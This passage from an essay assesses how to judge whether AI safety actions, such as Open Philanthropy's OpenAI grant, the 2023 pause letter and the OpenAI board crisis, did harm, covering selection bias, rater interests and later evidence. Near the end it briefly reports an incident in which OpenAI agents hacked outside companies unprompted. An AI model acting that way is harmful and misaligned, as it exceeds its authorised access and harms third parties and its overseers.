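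How specific a warning is also matters, because a critic who predicts a particular harm, how it will happen and roughly when runs a greater risk of being wrong than one who says only that something may backfire. Hoffman was fairly specific, since he named the competitor and the mechanism. But he described a race between two laboratories, not a consumer product that would draw in the whole technology industry.

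On the evidence so far, Open Philanthropy's decision looks like a defensible bet that it didn't fully justify in public. Whether the decision did net harm is a separate question. An evaluator calculating the reversal share should count every case in the right-hand column of this table, but only cases in the bottom right cell support the charge that people foresaw the harm and ignored it.

| | The grant did net good | The grant did net harm |
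|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision:** Open Philanthropy weighed the risk of a race and had good reason to accept it | A good bet that paid off | A good bet that lost; a reversal without a blunder |
| **Poor decision:** Open Philanthropy overlooked the risk, or dismissed it without good reason | A blunder that luck concealed | A foreseeable harm; a reversal and a blunder |

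## Correcting for actions nobody has judged

People have argued about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI for years, but most actions on a complete list will have no published verdict. Because people choose which actions to write about, the reversal share among judged actions may differ from the share among all actions.

### Which actions get a verdict

People are more likely to judge an action if it was large or famous, or if it helped a company that later grew. Christiano's work on human feedback has attracted years of detailed criticism largely because ChatGPT made it commercially important. If OpenAI had run out of money in 2018, hardly anyone would now ask whether founding it did harm.

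Leaving out the unjudged actions can push the share in either direction. Quiet failures and quiet successes belong in the denominator, so losing them makes harm look too common. Quiet harms belong in the numerator too, and losing them makes harm look too rare. The result depends on how likely harmful actions are to get a verdict, compared with all the others:

> odds of harm among judged actions = true odds × (chance that a harmful action gets a verdict ÷ chance that any other action does)

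If 10 percent of actions did harm, the odds of harm are 1 to 9. If harmful actions are three times as likely as others to be judged, the odds among judged actions are 1 to 3, and the share that did harm appears to be 25 percent. If they are only a third as likely to be judged, the odds are 1 to 27, and the share appears to be less than 4 percent.

Nobody knows this ratio for AI safety. It is probably above one for company foundings, because companies that seem to have done harm attract critics. It may be below one for small grants. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, assessed such grants individually but published only two assessments. He worried that a bad review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that some of his judgements were wrong. Most of the harmful results in crime prevention were also unpublished.

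### Worst-case bounds

The simplest honest correction makes no assumption about who gets judged. It calculates the share twice, first as if none of the unjudged actions did harm and then as if all of them did. If *n* is the number of actions on the list, *h* the number judged harmful and *u* the number unjudged, then:

> lowest share = *h* ÷ *n*
>
> highest share = (*h* + *u*) ÷ *n*

In an invented list of 40 celebrated actions, critics have judged 15 and found six harmful, which is 6 ÷ 15, or 40 percent of those judged. The share for all 40 is between 6 ÷ 40 = 15 percent, if none of the 25 unjudged actions were harmful, and 31 ÷ 40 = 77.5 percent, if all of them were. The gap between these bounds is always the number of unjudged actions divided by the total, *u* ÷ *n*, whatever the verdicts were. Here it is 62.5 percentage points.

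These bounds assume that the 15 verdicts are right, so contested verdicts widen the range further. In the earlier invented example of 20 interventions, the range of 10 to 35 percent allowed for contested cases but assumed that none of the seven interventions without a verdict did harm. Counting all seven as harmful raises the upper bound to 70 percent.

An action counts as judged if someone has argued that it changed nothing, even if nobody has called it harmful or beneficial. A petition judged this way counts as harmless, which narrows the range. A complaint that a company dropped a policy isn't enough to count the policy as judged.

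The best way to narrow the range further is to judge some of the unjudged actions. In the example, an evaluator could draw 10 of the 25 at random and investigate them. Fifteen would remain unjudged, so the gap between the bounds would shrink from 62.5 percentage points to 37.5.

Drawing the 10 actions at random also makes it possible to estimate how many of the other 15 did harm. If two of the 10 did harm, the best guess is that five of the 25 did, which makes 11 harmful actions out of 40, or 27.5 percent. The table shows how this estimate changes with the number of harmful actions the evaluator finds. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts for random variation in which actions are drawn.

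| Harmful actions among the 10 | Worst-case bounds | Best estimate for all 40 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15–52.5% | 15% | 15–30% |
| 2 | 20–57.5% | 27.5% | 20–45% |
| 5 | 27.5–65% | 46% | 32.5–60% |

Ten investigations would therefore narrow a nearly useless range to a fairly informative one. But if the evaluator picks the 10 actions that are easiest to look up, only the worst-case bounds apply. Some investigations will fail to reach a verdict, and those actions have to stay in the unjudged group, because replacing them with easier cases would bias the sample in the same way.

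### Reviews of whole rounds of grants

A few people have tried to review a complete set of actions instead of the famous ones. The most useful attempt is Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. The fund made small grants for work on AI risk and other long-term problems, and the grantees had by then had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each one on Google and two forums, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the effort.

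| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Not evaluated because of a conflict of interest | 5 | $195,000 |

He reached a judgement on 17 of the 28 grants, and 11 of those (65 percent) did at least as well as expected. The success rate for all 28 could be anywhere from 39 percent, if every unjudged grant fell short, to 79 percent, if every one did at least as well as expected.

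The six grants with very little information averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the grants he judged. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find, though he had at first been inclined to treat a lack of information as failure. An evaluator who counts every project without information as a failure will get some of them wrong.

The review can't show how many of the 28 grants did harm, because none of its categories is for harm. A grant that achieved nothing and a grant that made things worse would both be "not successful". A harmful grant could also be rated a success, so based on the ratings alone, the share that did harm could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. For example, Sempere rated a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected, partly because average views had risen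 from about 20,000 to 107,000. He noted that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain. There is no reason to think the videos did harm, but if they had sent more viewers into capabilities work than into safety, the view count would have been just as high.

Someone could repeat the exercise, asking about harm. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists 21 grantees and explains some of the reasoning behind the grants, so most of the list predates the results. The fund is now closing, and in *Closing the LTFF* one of its managers says its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, but gives no count of how the grants turned out.

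Other funders' reviews have similar limits. Manifund lets experts called regrantors give away part of its money. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson gave what he called "low-confidence hot takes" on three grants he thought were awesome. One was $143,200 for the research group Timaeus, whose successes included papers, a conference and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Anyone worried that safety research speeds up AI would want to know what those companies did with the ideas. The subtitle of the published version, Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, also mentions "some less good fits", but a grant can fit a funding programme poorly without doing harm.

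Manifund has since put all its regrants on a public dashboard, which would make a good denominator for a rate of harm. But *Regranting in 2026* estimates a tenfold return on the $335,000 that regrantors gave to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, based on a later funding round of about $20 million. That measure would make Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI one of the best in history, because it counts an organization's growth, which shows that a grant mattered but not whether it helped.

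The blog Astral Codex Ten asked every grantee in two rounds for an update. Its grants cover many fields besides AI. In the first set of updates, *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". One grantee rated an antibiotics project 8. Two years later, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* had no update from that project or from many others. Some of the requests had gone to spam folders. Missing replies probably don't bias the results much when the request went to spam, but they would when grantees were embarrassed about their project, and a reader can't tell which happened.

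All these reviews mainly assess whether a project met its goals, but meeting a goal may itself cause harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says that for many AI policy goals, the funder didn't know whether success would be good or bad for society, which it calls "sign uncertainty". The funder often gave such goals low priority for that reason. To detect harm, reviewers need to ask separately what the grant made worse and look for evidence beyond the grantee's own report.

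### Ideas that nobody published

Restraint is the hardest case, because a decision not to publish or build something leaves little evidence. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described an example in reply to Ngo's essay *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write out their reasoning, and how much more they could do with the right software around them. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went back to its theoretical work.

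Kulveit complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026. Ngo replied that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay smaller.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2018 decision to keep most of its research private went further. According to Ngo, the institute was worried about *capabilities externalities*, side effects of safety research that make AI systems more powerful or bring them sooner. The policy is public, so people can praise or criticise it, but they can't judge the research the institute withheld. Withholding it may have prevented a dangerous advance, or merely hidden work that nobody could have used. Sam Marks argued in the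 same discussion that keeping research secret holds back scientific progress.

#### How missing restraint lowers the record

Suppose a group has ten ideas, each of which would bring powerful AI forward by a week if published. It publishes two and withholds eight. Critics see only the two decisions to publish, and both count as harmful if harm means speeding up AI. If critics could see all ten decisions, they would count only 20 percent as harmful, because each of the other eight avoided speeding up AI by a week.

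The movement's total effect is different, because it is measured against a world without the movement. If the group had never existed, nobody would have lost the two weeks, and the eight withheld ideas wouldn't have mattered. Withholding one's own idea avoids a harm but doesn't make up for another. Persuading somebody else to hold back can do good even by this measure, and this also tends to go unrecorded. One commenter on Ngo's essay had pressed EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting widely, but is now unsure whether this made any difference and might not do it again.

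The reversal share covers only celebrated actions, so leaving out private restraint doesn't distort it. But if that restraint mostly helped, leaving it out makes the movement's whole record look worse than it was. Marks pointed out a related bias in retrospective assessments, which favour action, especially action that brings more power, because the effects of doing something are easier to observe than the effects of not doing it. As a result, the people who built things get the credit for whatever went well.

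#### Why claims of restraint are hard to check

Another commenter wrote that "anyone can claim to have not done stuff". A convincing claim needs evidence that the person had the idea, that it would have worked, and that they held it back for safety rather than because they were busy or unsure of it. Even then, someone else may have published the idea a month later. Other developers later built the things Kulveit's group had discussed, so the group's silence could at most have delayed them.

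Declining a job is just as hard to verify. One reader noted that people usually can't distinguish a researcher who refused to join an AI company from one who couldn't have got in. Kulveit's example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who became known for his integrity after he left OpenAI and criticised it. Kulveit argued that few people would have noticed if Kokotajlo had refused to join.

One commenter suggested posting *hashes* of dangerous ideas. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter of the document changes the code, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the document from the code. A group could publish the code today and the document once others have had the same idea. Anyone could then recalculate the code to check that the group had already written the document when it published the code.

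Another researcher had considered this and decided it wasn't worth the effort, because proving that an idea was good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A group could also cheat by posting codes for 100 guesses and revealing only the three that came true, so it would have to reveal all of them eventually. The codes also wouldn't show why the group had kept quiet.

Worst-case bounds don't help here either, because calculating them requires knowing how many actions there were. A list of 40 celebrated actions can include at most 40 harmful ones, but nobody knows how many ideas safety researchers have kept to themselves.

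### What to print beside the percentage

Anyone who reports a share of harmful interventions should also give the number judged, the number unjudged and the worst-case bounds, even in a headline or summary. For the invented list, the report would be: "Critics judged 15 of 40 actions and found six harmful (40 percent). Nobody has judged the other 25, so the share for all 40 is between 15 and 77.5 percent."

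Each yardstick needs its own line. If an evaluator has investigated a random sample of the unjudged actions, the report should also include the sample size and the number of investigations that reached a verdict. It should list known cases of private restraint separately, with the evidence for each, and exclude them from the percentage.

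## Weighing the interests of those who give verdicts

Most people who publish verdicts on AI safety's record work in the field, fund it, or campaign against part of it. They know its history better than outsiders do, but they have a stake in the answer. The same position often gives someone a reason to defend one action and condemn another.

| Who judges | Reason to say an action helped | Reason to say it did harm |
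|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | It justifies their job and protects the value of their shares | The action was a rival company's |
| Funders | They paid for it | They want to fund something else |
| Former employees | They helped to do it | It explains why they left and wins them attention |
| Advocates of a rival strategy | It was their strategy | It frees people and money for their strategy |
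| Investors | It makes their companies look trustworthy | It discredits rules that would slow those companies |
| Officials | They supported it | They oppose regulation |
| Authors | They need the people involved to keep talking to them | A disaster sells more books |

Sam Marks, who defended the field's record in reply to Ngo, leads a team at Anthropic. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, he warned people choosing a career that staff at AI companies may select favourable evidence or overstate the good their employer does. He also publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable and he would have to argue for publishing it with colleagues who don't want to help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check all the work he is defending.

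Funders have reputations to protect. Open Philanthropy at least disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's staff when it explained its grant.

Carl Shulman, who argued that a pause would do more good later, may have a financial interest in the question. A commenter on Ngo's essay identified him as research director and co-portfolio manager of Situational Awareness, the fund that put $400 million into chip production. A pause would probably hurt such a fund, but if Shulman made the argument before he joined, the job can't explain why he made it.

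Officials may not give their real reasons. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill based on ideas from AI safety such as testing models before release. He wrote that small models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The newsletter essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024) agrees with him but argues that his main reasons were probably political.

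Ngo thinks Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* often tries to "score points" against the technology industry. Authors also have a reason to say that only OpenAI could have started the race, since that makes a better story than a race that was coming anyway.

### Verdicts that stayed unpublished

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been getting departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) relayed another post's summary of the terms. According to that summary, the standard agreement also barred signers for life from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, investors and suppliers. Anyone who admitted signing it could lose the value of their OpenAI shares.

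*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* guessed that these agreements had hidden more disputes like the one that led to Anthropic's founding. Nobody can count the verdicts people kept to themselves, but the agreements clearly biased public verdicts toward praise, because they discouraged only criticism. Suppose five of ten former employees think OpenAI did harm, and four of those five stay silent while the other six people speak. Then one of the six public verdicts (17 percent) is critical, compared with half of all ten.

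Christiano signed the standard agreement, though he disagrees with the legal and practical analysis in the post that the reader cited. He had not discussed this publicly until someone asked him in September 2026. If he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, it bound him when he published his defence of his RLHF work in 2023, and his readers didn't know. He could probably have criticised his own research without breaking the agreement. He says he owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the US government's standards agency and owns none now, but that doesn't establish whether he owned any in 2023.

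People also stay silent when no contract requires it. The former DeepMind employee who described the company's guidance on existential risk declined to say much about DeepMind's distrust of other laboratories, explaining that their communications training still influenced them too strongly.

While writing his essay, Ngo found that he had once strong-downvoted an early critique by Adam Shimi of the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies. A strong downvote lowers a post's score more than an ordinary one does, so fewer people are likely to read the post. Ngo thinks he downvoted it because he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and says the discovery horrified him. His interest at the time affected both what he said and which verdicts other people saw.

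Money can also make criticism easier. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* observes that pursuing the truth is riskier for researchers who are younger and less independently wealthy. Critics who can take that risk may therefore be people who made their money from the companies they criticise.

A writer's interests can also change after a verdict. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and safety committee. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Ngo said he was sad and disappointed, and left the online workspace of Constellation, a hub for AI safety researchers, because of Christiano's influence there. The appointment can't have biased what Christiano wrote in 2023, but he would now be writing about OpenAI as one of its overseers.

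### How much sponsorship matters in medicine

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio of 1 would mean that a given outcome was equally common in both kinds of study.

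| What the studies reported | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

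If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 industry studies would do so. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use.

The industry studies were more likely than the others to have satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), and the reviewers found no difference in how they assigned patients to groups or followed them up. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias can't explain the difference in results. A company could, for example, run a trial that passes every one of these checks but compares its product with a weak competitor.

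Dividing the share of favourable AI safety verdicts from company staff by 1.34 would be the wrong way to correct for bias, because the review covers only drugs and medical devices. The ratio also requires a comparison group without the sponsor's stake, and most people who know AI safety well have a stake of some kind in it. It measures only sponsors' bias, but critics of AI safety have interests too. Even in medicine, the ratio is an average, so it can't show which studies are biased.

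Some of the findings are still useful. The conclusions of industry studies matched their results less often than those of other studies, which is a reason to give more weight to a verdict's evidence than to its summary. The industry studies were also well blinded, so even careful work can favour whoever paid for it.

### Why an interest doesn't refute a verdict

A speaker's interest matters most when the audience has to take their word for something. One of the benefits Marks listed is that AI models write out their reasoning in readable language. Other people can check whether they do, and knowing that he works for Anthropic doesn't help answer that question.

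Even then, a verdict from someone with a stake in it is weak evidence for its conclusion, not evidence against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance an action did harm, and that a defender would deny harm 95 percent of the time if the action did none and 80 percent of the time if it did some. A denial lowers the chance of harm only from 20 to about 17 percent. An admission raises it to 50 percent, because this defender is four times as likely to admit harm when it is real. For a critic who condemns nearly everything, a concession that an action did no harm is much stronger evidence than another accusation.

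### Four tests, applied to both sides

These questions help to show how far to rely on a speaker's judgement:

1. Does the verdict go against the speaker's interest?
2. Did the speaker make the same judgement before the outcome?
3. Does the speaker name evidence that would change it?
4. Does the speaker apply the same standard to their own side?

Ngo and Christiano are a good pair to try them on, since they disagree about the same research and both worked at OpenAI.

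Christiano was judging his own work, so his admission that most of the follow-up research didn't work well deserves more weight than his claim that RLHF mattered little. Ngo calls Christiano's assessment "very defensive". Ngo criticises OpenAI, which paid him, and includes himself among those at fault. He says the money and prestige he got there should make people more sceptical of him. But one reader pointed out that his contrarian posts have also won him respect, probably more than he had at OpenAI. Ngo is also promoting a rival approach, agent foundations, which studies the theory of how agents think and act. He says he is writing the series in significant part to persuade talented people to do more foundational research, so his attack on mainstream alignment work serves an interest even if his criticism of OpenAI doesn't.

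One test is timing, meaning whether people recorded their views before the outcome was known. Ngo does badly on this test because he published his verdict in 2026 and had earlier voted down a critic. Christiano explained his general approach in public years before ChatGPT, so readers can compare the plan with the result. But he didn't publish his claim that RLHF had little commercial importance until after the launch. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says they argued at the time that WebGPT was a poor way to help with alignment. That claim would pass the test if somebody produced messages from the time that show it.

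Christiano does better on evidence. He estimated the lost time in weeks, so Habryka could dispute the figures one by one, and he named the argument against his work that he found most compelling. But Ngo complains that Christiano, who helped write the InstructGPT paper, left out its finding that raters preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger one.

Ngo thinks nobody can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals, which makes it hard to say what evidence would show that the research did good. He has changed his mind on narrower points. He conceded that Beth Barnes's objection to the InstructGPT comparison could greatly reduce its hundredfold figure. When a reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had liked OpenAI's RLHF paper, Ngo became slightly more inclined to think RLHF had been a reasonable bet. Another reader then pointed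 out that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper, mainly for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too far.

*Consistency.* Christiano applied the same counterfactual to RLHF's benefits as to its harms. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That was frank for a new director, though readers understood that he had softened his tone because of the role. Ngo could find no public criticism by Christiano from his time as an employee.

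Ngo distrusts other people's claims when they are very hard to check, yet he says that agent foundations is "going great" and that the intuitions behind this view are hard to convey. Marks objected that Ngo is overconfident in his ability to recognise real progress. Ngo has said he will reconsider how he spends his time if he hasn't made significant progress by the end of the year, but he will judge that himself.

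Each man passes some of the four tests and fails others. A coder should record the results beside each verdict but shouldn't discard the verdicts that do badly, because they may contain the best evidence. The coder also shouldn't combine the results into a score, because nobody knows how much each test should count.

### A panel of opponents

Another way to deal with raters' interests is to recruit people whose interests conflict and give them the same evidence. A panel could have 12 raters, three from each of four groups: safety staff at AI companies, campaigners for a pause, researchers who favour a rival technical approach, and people who think the danger is overblown. Nobody would rate an action they carried out, paid for or received money from.

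For each action, a defender and a critic would prepare a case file together, noting any facts they dispute. They would replace names with descriptions such as "a laboratory" or "a funder". This won't disguise the founding of OpenAI, so raters should say whether they recognised the case, and the organisers should separately report the scores from raters who did.

Raters would first see only documents from before the outcome and score the decision from −3 (indefensible) to 3 (clearly right). After submitting that score, they would receive the rest of the file and score the effect on each yardstick from −3 (very harmful) to 3 (very helpful), or answer "can't tell". They would work alone and discuss the cases only after submitting every score.

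The organisers should publish how often the groups agreed and correct this for chance. Suppose company staff and campaigners each judge 20 actions and each call four of them harmful, but only two are the same. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 percent. If each group had picked its four at random, they would still have agreed on 68 percent on average (0.2² + 0.8²). A common measure called *kappa* gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

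> kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Some of the 80 percent agreement would occur by chance, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The reversal share in this example is 10 percent if we count only the two actions that both groups call harmful, and 30 percent if we count all six that at least one group calls harmful.

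A panel could also measure the field's own bias. If company staff called 70 percent of the companies' actions helpful and the other raters called 50 percent of them helpful, the ratio would be 1.4. The organisers should calculate the same ratio for campaigners judging campaigns. Some of the difference would come from honest disagreement about AI, but the figure would be more relevant than one borrowed from drug trials.

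Nobody appears to have run such a panel on AI safety's record. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter still hoped someone would attempt a proper accounting with numbers. Ngo doesn't want a central body to pass judgement, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough. He would rather have individuals demand honest public conversations. His objection applies more strongly to a panel that issues a single ruling than to one that publishes every rater's scores, which would let readers see where the groups disagreed and judge those cases for themselves.

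## Checking whether verdicts of harm have held up

A panel can show how much today's judges disagree, but a verdict that everybody accepts today may still look wrong in three years. In medicine, systematic reviews provide a check, and they refuted about 8 percent of the reversals on which they reached a conclusion. Nobody reviews verdicts on AI safety that way, so an evaluator has to compare old verdicts with what happened next.

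Each verdict below gets one of four findings. It is *upheld* if later evidence supports the claimed harm, *weakened* if later events make the harm look smaller or less likely, and *overturned* if something it relied on turned out to be false. It is *undecidable* if events fit both the verdict and its opposite.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake of treating a verdict of harm as false because the cause later did well. People who campaigned for a slowdown in 2023 and saw AI companies call for one in 2026 may want to take the credit, but they need evidence of a connection as much as their critics do.

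### The language model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam, and it released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. Some outside researchers welcomed this as practice for when a model really was dangerous.

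Others mocked it. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing science by making the results hard to reproduce. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote within days that OpenAI seemed to think its technology was different from what everyone else in the field was building.

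The critics were mostly right about GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some users did put the model to unpleasant use on a smaller scale. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls early work at OpenAI to stop users from getting it to write pornography, including pornography about children.

The harm to science was small, though, because other scientists had to wait only about six months for an equivalent model. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019. Spammers could have used that copy too, so any good the delay did was limited in the same way.

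If the announcement had worked as hype, rival companies should have reacted, but DeepMind paid GPT-2 little attention. Withholding a language model also no longer seems ridiculous. AI companies now have unreleased systems that have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall.

The verdict of harm is therefore weaker. A critic could still argue that OpenAI learned from GPT-2 to use safety as an excuse for secrecy, which later suited its business, but that argument lacks evidence of why OpenAI kept later models closed. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, so it soon had a commercial reason to keep models closed. Records of its internal discussions about how to release GPT-3 would help separate the two motives.

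### The pause letter and a premature obituary

The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought they were asking for far too little. But he gave the letter some praise in *Time*, writing that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed.

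Within days, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other critics of language models published a statement saying that the letter did harm by feeding hype about AI and distracting people from the harm that companies were already doing. The best-known later judgement, by the economist Tyler Cowen, is weaker because it claims only that the petition failed. He wrote that it "got nowhere" in a 2024 column about the death of the safety movement, which ran in The Irish Times and Financial Advisor.

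Cowen cited several signs from that spring as evidence that the movement was dead. A group of senators led by Chuck Schumer wanted federal support for AI research and an American lead over China. The big companies had all released better models, and stock markets were reaching new highs, which he thought they wouldn't do if the end of the world were near. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who had signed the pause letter, had since published a model in which AI added only modestly to world output. Cowen did not regret the movement's end, and thought the way to make AI safe was to build it, let people use it and fix the problems as they appeared.

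Two years later the movement was clearly active. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at the launch. By November there were more than 1,300.

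On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, summarise it as a call for the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it within days.

President Trump rejected a slowdown days after CEOs called for one, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with the administration. In December the White House announced dates for the companies to hire outside auditors and set up internal controls (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with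 signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but none of these commitments requires anyone to slow down.

Cowen's claim that the movement had died turned out to be wrong, but his observation that the federal government was more interested in accelerating AI than in hindering it has held up well. A reader who checked only one of these claims would get the wrong idea of his judgement.

#### Did the 2023 letter lead to the 2026 one?

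The pause letter is only one possible explanation for the change. Townhall's columnist presents the July statement as a response to the Hugging Face incident of the same month, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies without being told to. The statement doesn't mention the incident and instead cites AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Dawn Song, commenting on the statement, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan wrote that AI progress had repeatedly surprised her, however often she updated her predictions.

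All of these causes would have existed without the 2023 letter. The requests also differ, since the earlier signatories wanted an immediate pause and the later ones want the means to slow down if necessary. The later organisers may have asked for something more modest because the first letter failed, or they may never have thought about that failure.

A later success is weak evidence for an earlier action if the success was likely anyway. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that AI companies would call for a slowdown by 2026 if the pause letter had no effect, and a 70 percent chance if it helped (both figures are invented). Someone who began with even odds that the letter helped should raise them only to 54 percent after seeing the companies' calls:

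> 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.54

Drafts of the 2026 statement that refer to the first letter, or signatories who say the letter changed their minds, would be better evidence that the letter influenced the statement.

People who think the 2023 letter backfired have the same problem. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that the president is mainly concerned about competition with China, and that he and his allies dismiss warnings about AI as overblown or self-serving. They could hold those views without the letter. To show that it hardened them, a critic would need officials who cite it, or polls showing that it turned people against the cause. Existing polls don't suggest lasting damage. Townhall mentions one from September 2026 in which most respondents, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.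 But this doesn't show whether public support would have been higher or lower without the letter, so the verdict that it backfired can't be settled either way.

Carl Shulman worried that an early pause would use up the opportunity for a later one. Support for slowing down AI grew between 2023 and 2026, which at least shows that early calls for a pause did not exhaust that support.

### Five days at OpenAI

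On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the company agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Critics then called the board's action harmful for opposite reasons. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that week that the directors had misapplied the ideas of effective altruism and could have set back the benefits of AI. Many people in AI safety feared instead that the board had wasted its influence, because directors who stayed quiet would have kept their seats and perhaps used them later for something more important.

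Khosla's fear did not come true, since OpenAI was soon growing faster than ever. The other verdict has held up better. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. That May the company disbanded its team working on the control of superhuman AI, and both of the team's leaders left.

The verdict of harm holds up on the question of who controls OpenAI, because the directors lost their seats after dismissing Altman, and he ended up in a stronger position. Whether the dismissal raised the chance of catastrophe is undecidable. The seats were valuable only if the board could have used them, and the staff revolt suggests that it couldn't. If directors lose their seats when they use their main legal power, they had little power to begin with. On this reading, the attempt revealed an existing weakness, and it was useful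 for the public to learn about it in 2023 rather than during a worse emergency.

An account of what the old board would have done in 2024 and 2025 is missing. Its members could say which decisions they would have opposed, and OpenAI's records could show whether anyone would have listened. It is also unclear whether the team's leaders left because of the failed dismissal or over disagreements that would have led them to leave anyway.

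Ngo judged the board more favourably in 2026, listing it, "to some extent", among the few clear examples of people in the field standing up to someone powerful. But this is praise for the directors' integrity, which is compatible with their decision having made things worse.

### California's vetoed bill and its successors

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio praised the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In a May 2024 column, Cowen mentioned, without naming it, a California bill that would require advance approval for advanced systems. That description overstates the version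 that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

Critics argue that the bill hardened opposition to AI regulation. In their view, investors who had paid little attention to state politics learned to fight safety laws and were ready for the next one. Some evidence supports this. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund later opposed the sponsor of a New York safety bill.

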